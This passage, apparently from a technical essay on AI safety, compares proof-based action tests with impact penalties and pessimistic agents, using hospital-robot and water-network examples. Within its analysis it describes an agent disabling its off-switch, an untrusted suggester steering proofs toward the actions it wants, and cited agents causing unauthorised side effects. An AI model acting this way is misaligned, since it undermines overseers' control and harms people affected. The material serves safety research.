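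Suppose the robot's auxiliary goals are to have both doors open and to keep its battery full, and that doing nothing gives 10 on each. Crossing the ward uses some charge, which lowers the second figure to 9. Locking the doors with a key also lowers the first to 8, and gluing them lowers it to 0. The penalties are 1, 3 and 11, and the scale is 20. Suppose also that the designers forgot to count the cost of repairing glued doors, and that glue gives a slightly better provable bound because nobody can unlock the doors during the crossing. With λ = 10, the figures are:

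| Action | Value counted by the designers | Provable lower bound | Relative reachability penalty | Value after attainable-utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the busy ward | 10 | −20 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Lock both doors with a key, then cross | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Glue both doors shut, then cross | 4 | 3.7 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

Among these actions, the highest-bound rule selects the glue, which makes a large change that is easy to analyse. Attainable utility preservation selects the ordinary crossing, which makes a small change that is harder to analyse. The choices differ because impact measures penalise change from a baseline, whereas the proof test in effect penalises difficulty of analysis.

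Turner and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds, where five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make agents cautious but still effective. However, too strong a penalty stopped agents from reaching the goal even when doing so was harmless. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, after which the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equalled the scale, so reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's strength, and agents with λ above 1 never reached it. Designers can at least see this cause and lower λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strength of a similar penalty automatically, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones.

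### Caution from the worst plausible model

An agent can also be cautious because it doesn't know how the world works. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many world-models and updates those probabilities with experience. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

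For example, suppose the hospital robot considers four models of how people behave:

| Model | Probability | Value of crossing the ward | Value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People step aside | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| People step aside slowly | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Some people don't notice the robot | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| People run into the robot | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.85, the robot considers the first two models and crosses the ward because 0.8 is better than 0.6. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third and takes the corridor because 0.5 is better than 0.3.

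This resembles the highest-bound rule. If the axioms allow several models and give no probabilities for them, a provable lower bound cannot exceed the value in the worst model. But Cohen and Hutter's agent may ignore very improbable models, and the length of a proof does not affect its choice. In general, no real computer could do the calculation, although Cohen and Hutter hope for practical approximations.

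Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the agent can hand decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward, and it always defers if that estimate is zero. The mentor therefore acts somewhat like a fallback, but the agent also learns from the results. If the true model is among those the agent considers, its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls toward zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, although heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to favour heads.

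Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that, for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. One possible model of the world matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, no observation can be stronger evidence against this model than against the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the model probably stays among those the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The designers don't need to describe the event or even be able to recognise it.

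The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model, and c is its initial probability for the zero-reward model, divided by w. If w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999, which is extreme pessimism.

Such an agent would probably not glue the ward doors shut if nobody had ever done so, even if this made the crossing much easier to analyse. It would be just as reluctant to produce an unprecedented cure, unless the mentor did so. Its bias toward the familiar weakens for a good reason. If months of observation made the third model in the table very improbable, the robot would start crossing the ward because of what it had learned about people.

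### Caution from a weak prover

A proof-based agent can become less cautious when its prover improves, even if nobody has learned anything new about the world. Suppose an agent runs a city's water network and has good equations for the flow. It can prove that small adjustments to the pumps save energy and keep the pressure within limits, but proofs about reversing the flow in the old mains take more computation than it is allowed. It therefore leaves the mains alone, and the engineers get used to this. Then somebody installs a better prover, and the agent proves that reversing the flow would save more energy. The verifier accepts the proof because neither the pressure rule nor the utility function covers sediment. The reversal stirs up decades of sediment and turns the tap water brown.

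The formal guarantee is as good as before, but the city has lost an unwritten protection that existed only because some proofs were too hard.

Supporters of proof-based safety hope and plan for better provers. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to build large libraries of routines with proofs about them, and Dalrymple and colleagues outline how to train a prover on the literature of mathematics and computer science. Given the results on VeriContest, designers should not expect any particular proof to remain too hard to find. A new library of lemmas can have the same effect as a better prover, so two agents with the same goals and axioms may not be equally cautious.

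Designers who count on certain actions remaining unproved are relying on the suggester being unable or unwilling to prove them. This is especially unreliable because the suggester is the part they don't trust. A suggester with aims of its own could practise proofs about the actions it wants and neglect the rest.

Missing axioms are a more reliable source of caution, because a longer proof search cannot supply them and trusted people can decide which ones to add. But a missing axiom blocks good actions as well as bad ones. An agent that is allowed to learn axioms from observation, like the shields that estimate how well a car brakes, can also add the missing ones itself.

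An explicit impact penalty can become too strict as an agent gets better at predicting, whereas a proof test becomes less strict as the agent gets better at proving. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that many environments are chaotic, so an ordinary movement may eventually change the weather. An agent that can predict such changes will attribute a large impact to almost everything it does, and may do nothing. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend limiting the agent's ability to predict, since it needs that ability to avoid side effects. They want measures that distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane.

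The caution produced by impact limits and by failed proofs changes as agents improve. Designers choose an impact measure and can test and revise it, but they don't choose how cautious failed proofs make an agent.

### Putting an impact limit in the target theorem

Designers who want low-impact actions can require a proof of low impact. The target theorem would then have two parts:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)) and I(o, a) ≤ k

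Here I is a measure of impact and k is the limit. If I is the scaled attainable-utility penalty and k = 0.2, locking the ward doors with a key passes with a penalty of 0.15, while gluing them fails with a penalty of 0.55. Crossing the busy ward still fails because the robot cannot prove the first part. The impact limit only removes actions, so it cannot restore any good action that the proof test excludes.

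Tests of current agents give some reason to add the second part. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of runs caused an unauthorised side effect, such as contacting the wrong person. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% made an unauthorised change. These agents did not have to prove anything, but a proof that the goal was achieved would not have excluded such changes. Some developers already limit actions by other means. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions one guard that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse and another that gives each call only the permissions it needs.

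Low impact could be hard to prove, because the attainable-utility penalty depends on the best the agent could achieve on every auxiliary goal. But the agent doesn't always need to know these values. If an action provably leaves everything relevant to a goal unchanged, the unknown value cancels out, as the value of the seedlings did in the greenhouse. Low impact is therefore easiest to prove for actions that leave most things unchanged. If low impact is the target theorem, a bias toward easy proofs would also be a bias toward low impact, which the original theorem doesn't ensure.

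The impact measure must cover delayed effects, or easy proofs will be misleading. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at once keeps it on indefinitely, but if it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so comparing the two actions gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being switched off gives 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With γ = 0.996, as in most of their experiments, that is 250. An agent could truthfully prove that the first penalty is small. To capture the real effect, the theorem has to cover more steps of both futures, which makes the proof harder.

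An explicit limit on impact also needs a baseline to measure impact against, and Krakovna and colleagues show how two obvious choices go wrong. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put the vase back after collecting the reward, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

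A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes both incentives. But Lindner and colleagues note that it also removes the incentive to undo harm. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping may let in a wind that knocks over a vase. If the agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, it gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field still needs a baseline that discourages only harmful undoing.

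A stepwise baseline causes a further problem when the target theorem sets a limit for each action. If the limit is 0.2 and an agent takes a hundred actions with an impact of 0.1 each, every action passes, although together they may change a great deal. The designers could limit the running total instead, but then an agent that kept making small, useful repairs would eventually reach the limit.

A fixed limit also blocks worthwhile large changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires irreversibly breaking eggs. They prefer a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. The target theorem would then state that the gain over the fallback is at least λ times the impact. But an error in the utility function could then justify a large impact, which the limit was meant to prevent. Designers who distrust their utility function therefore have reason to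 accept a fixed limit, even though it blocks some worthwhile changes.

The baseline should sometimes differ from the fallback. If a factory's fallback is an emergency shutdown, measuring impact from the fallback would make normal production look like a drastic change. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a car on a motorway, as Lindner and colleagues point out, because the car would probably crash. Steering safely would then count as a large impact, and a strict limit would forbid it. The car's baseline would have to be something like staying in lane at a safe distance from other traffic, and the designers would have to define that formally before the agent could prove anything about its impact.
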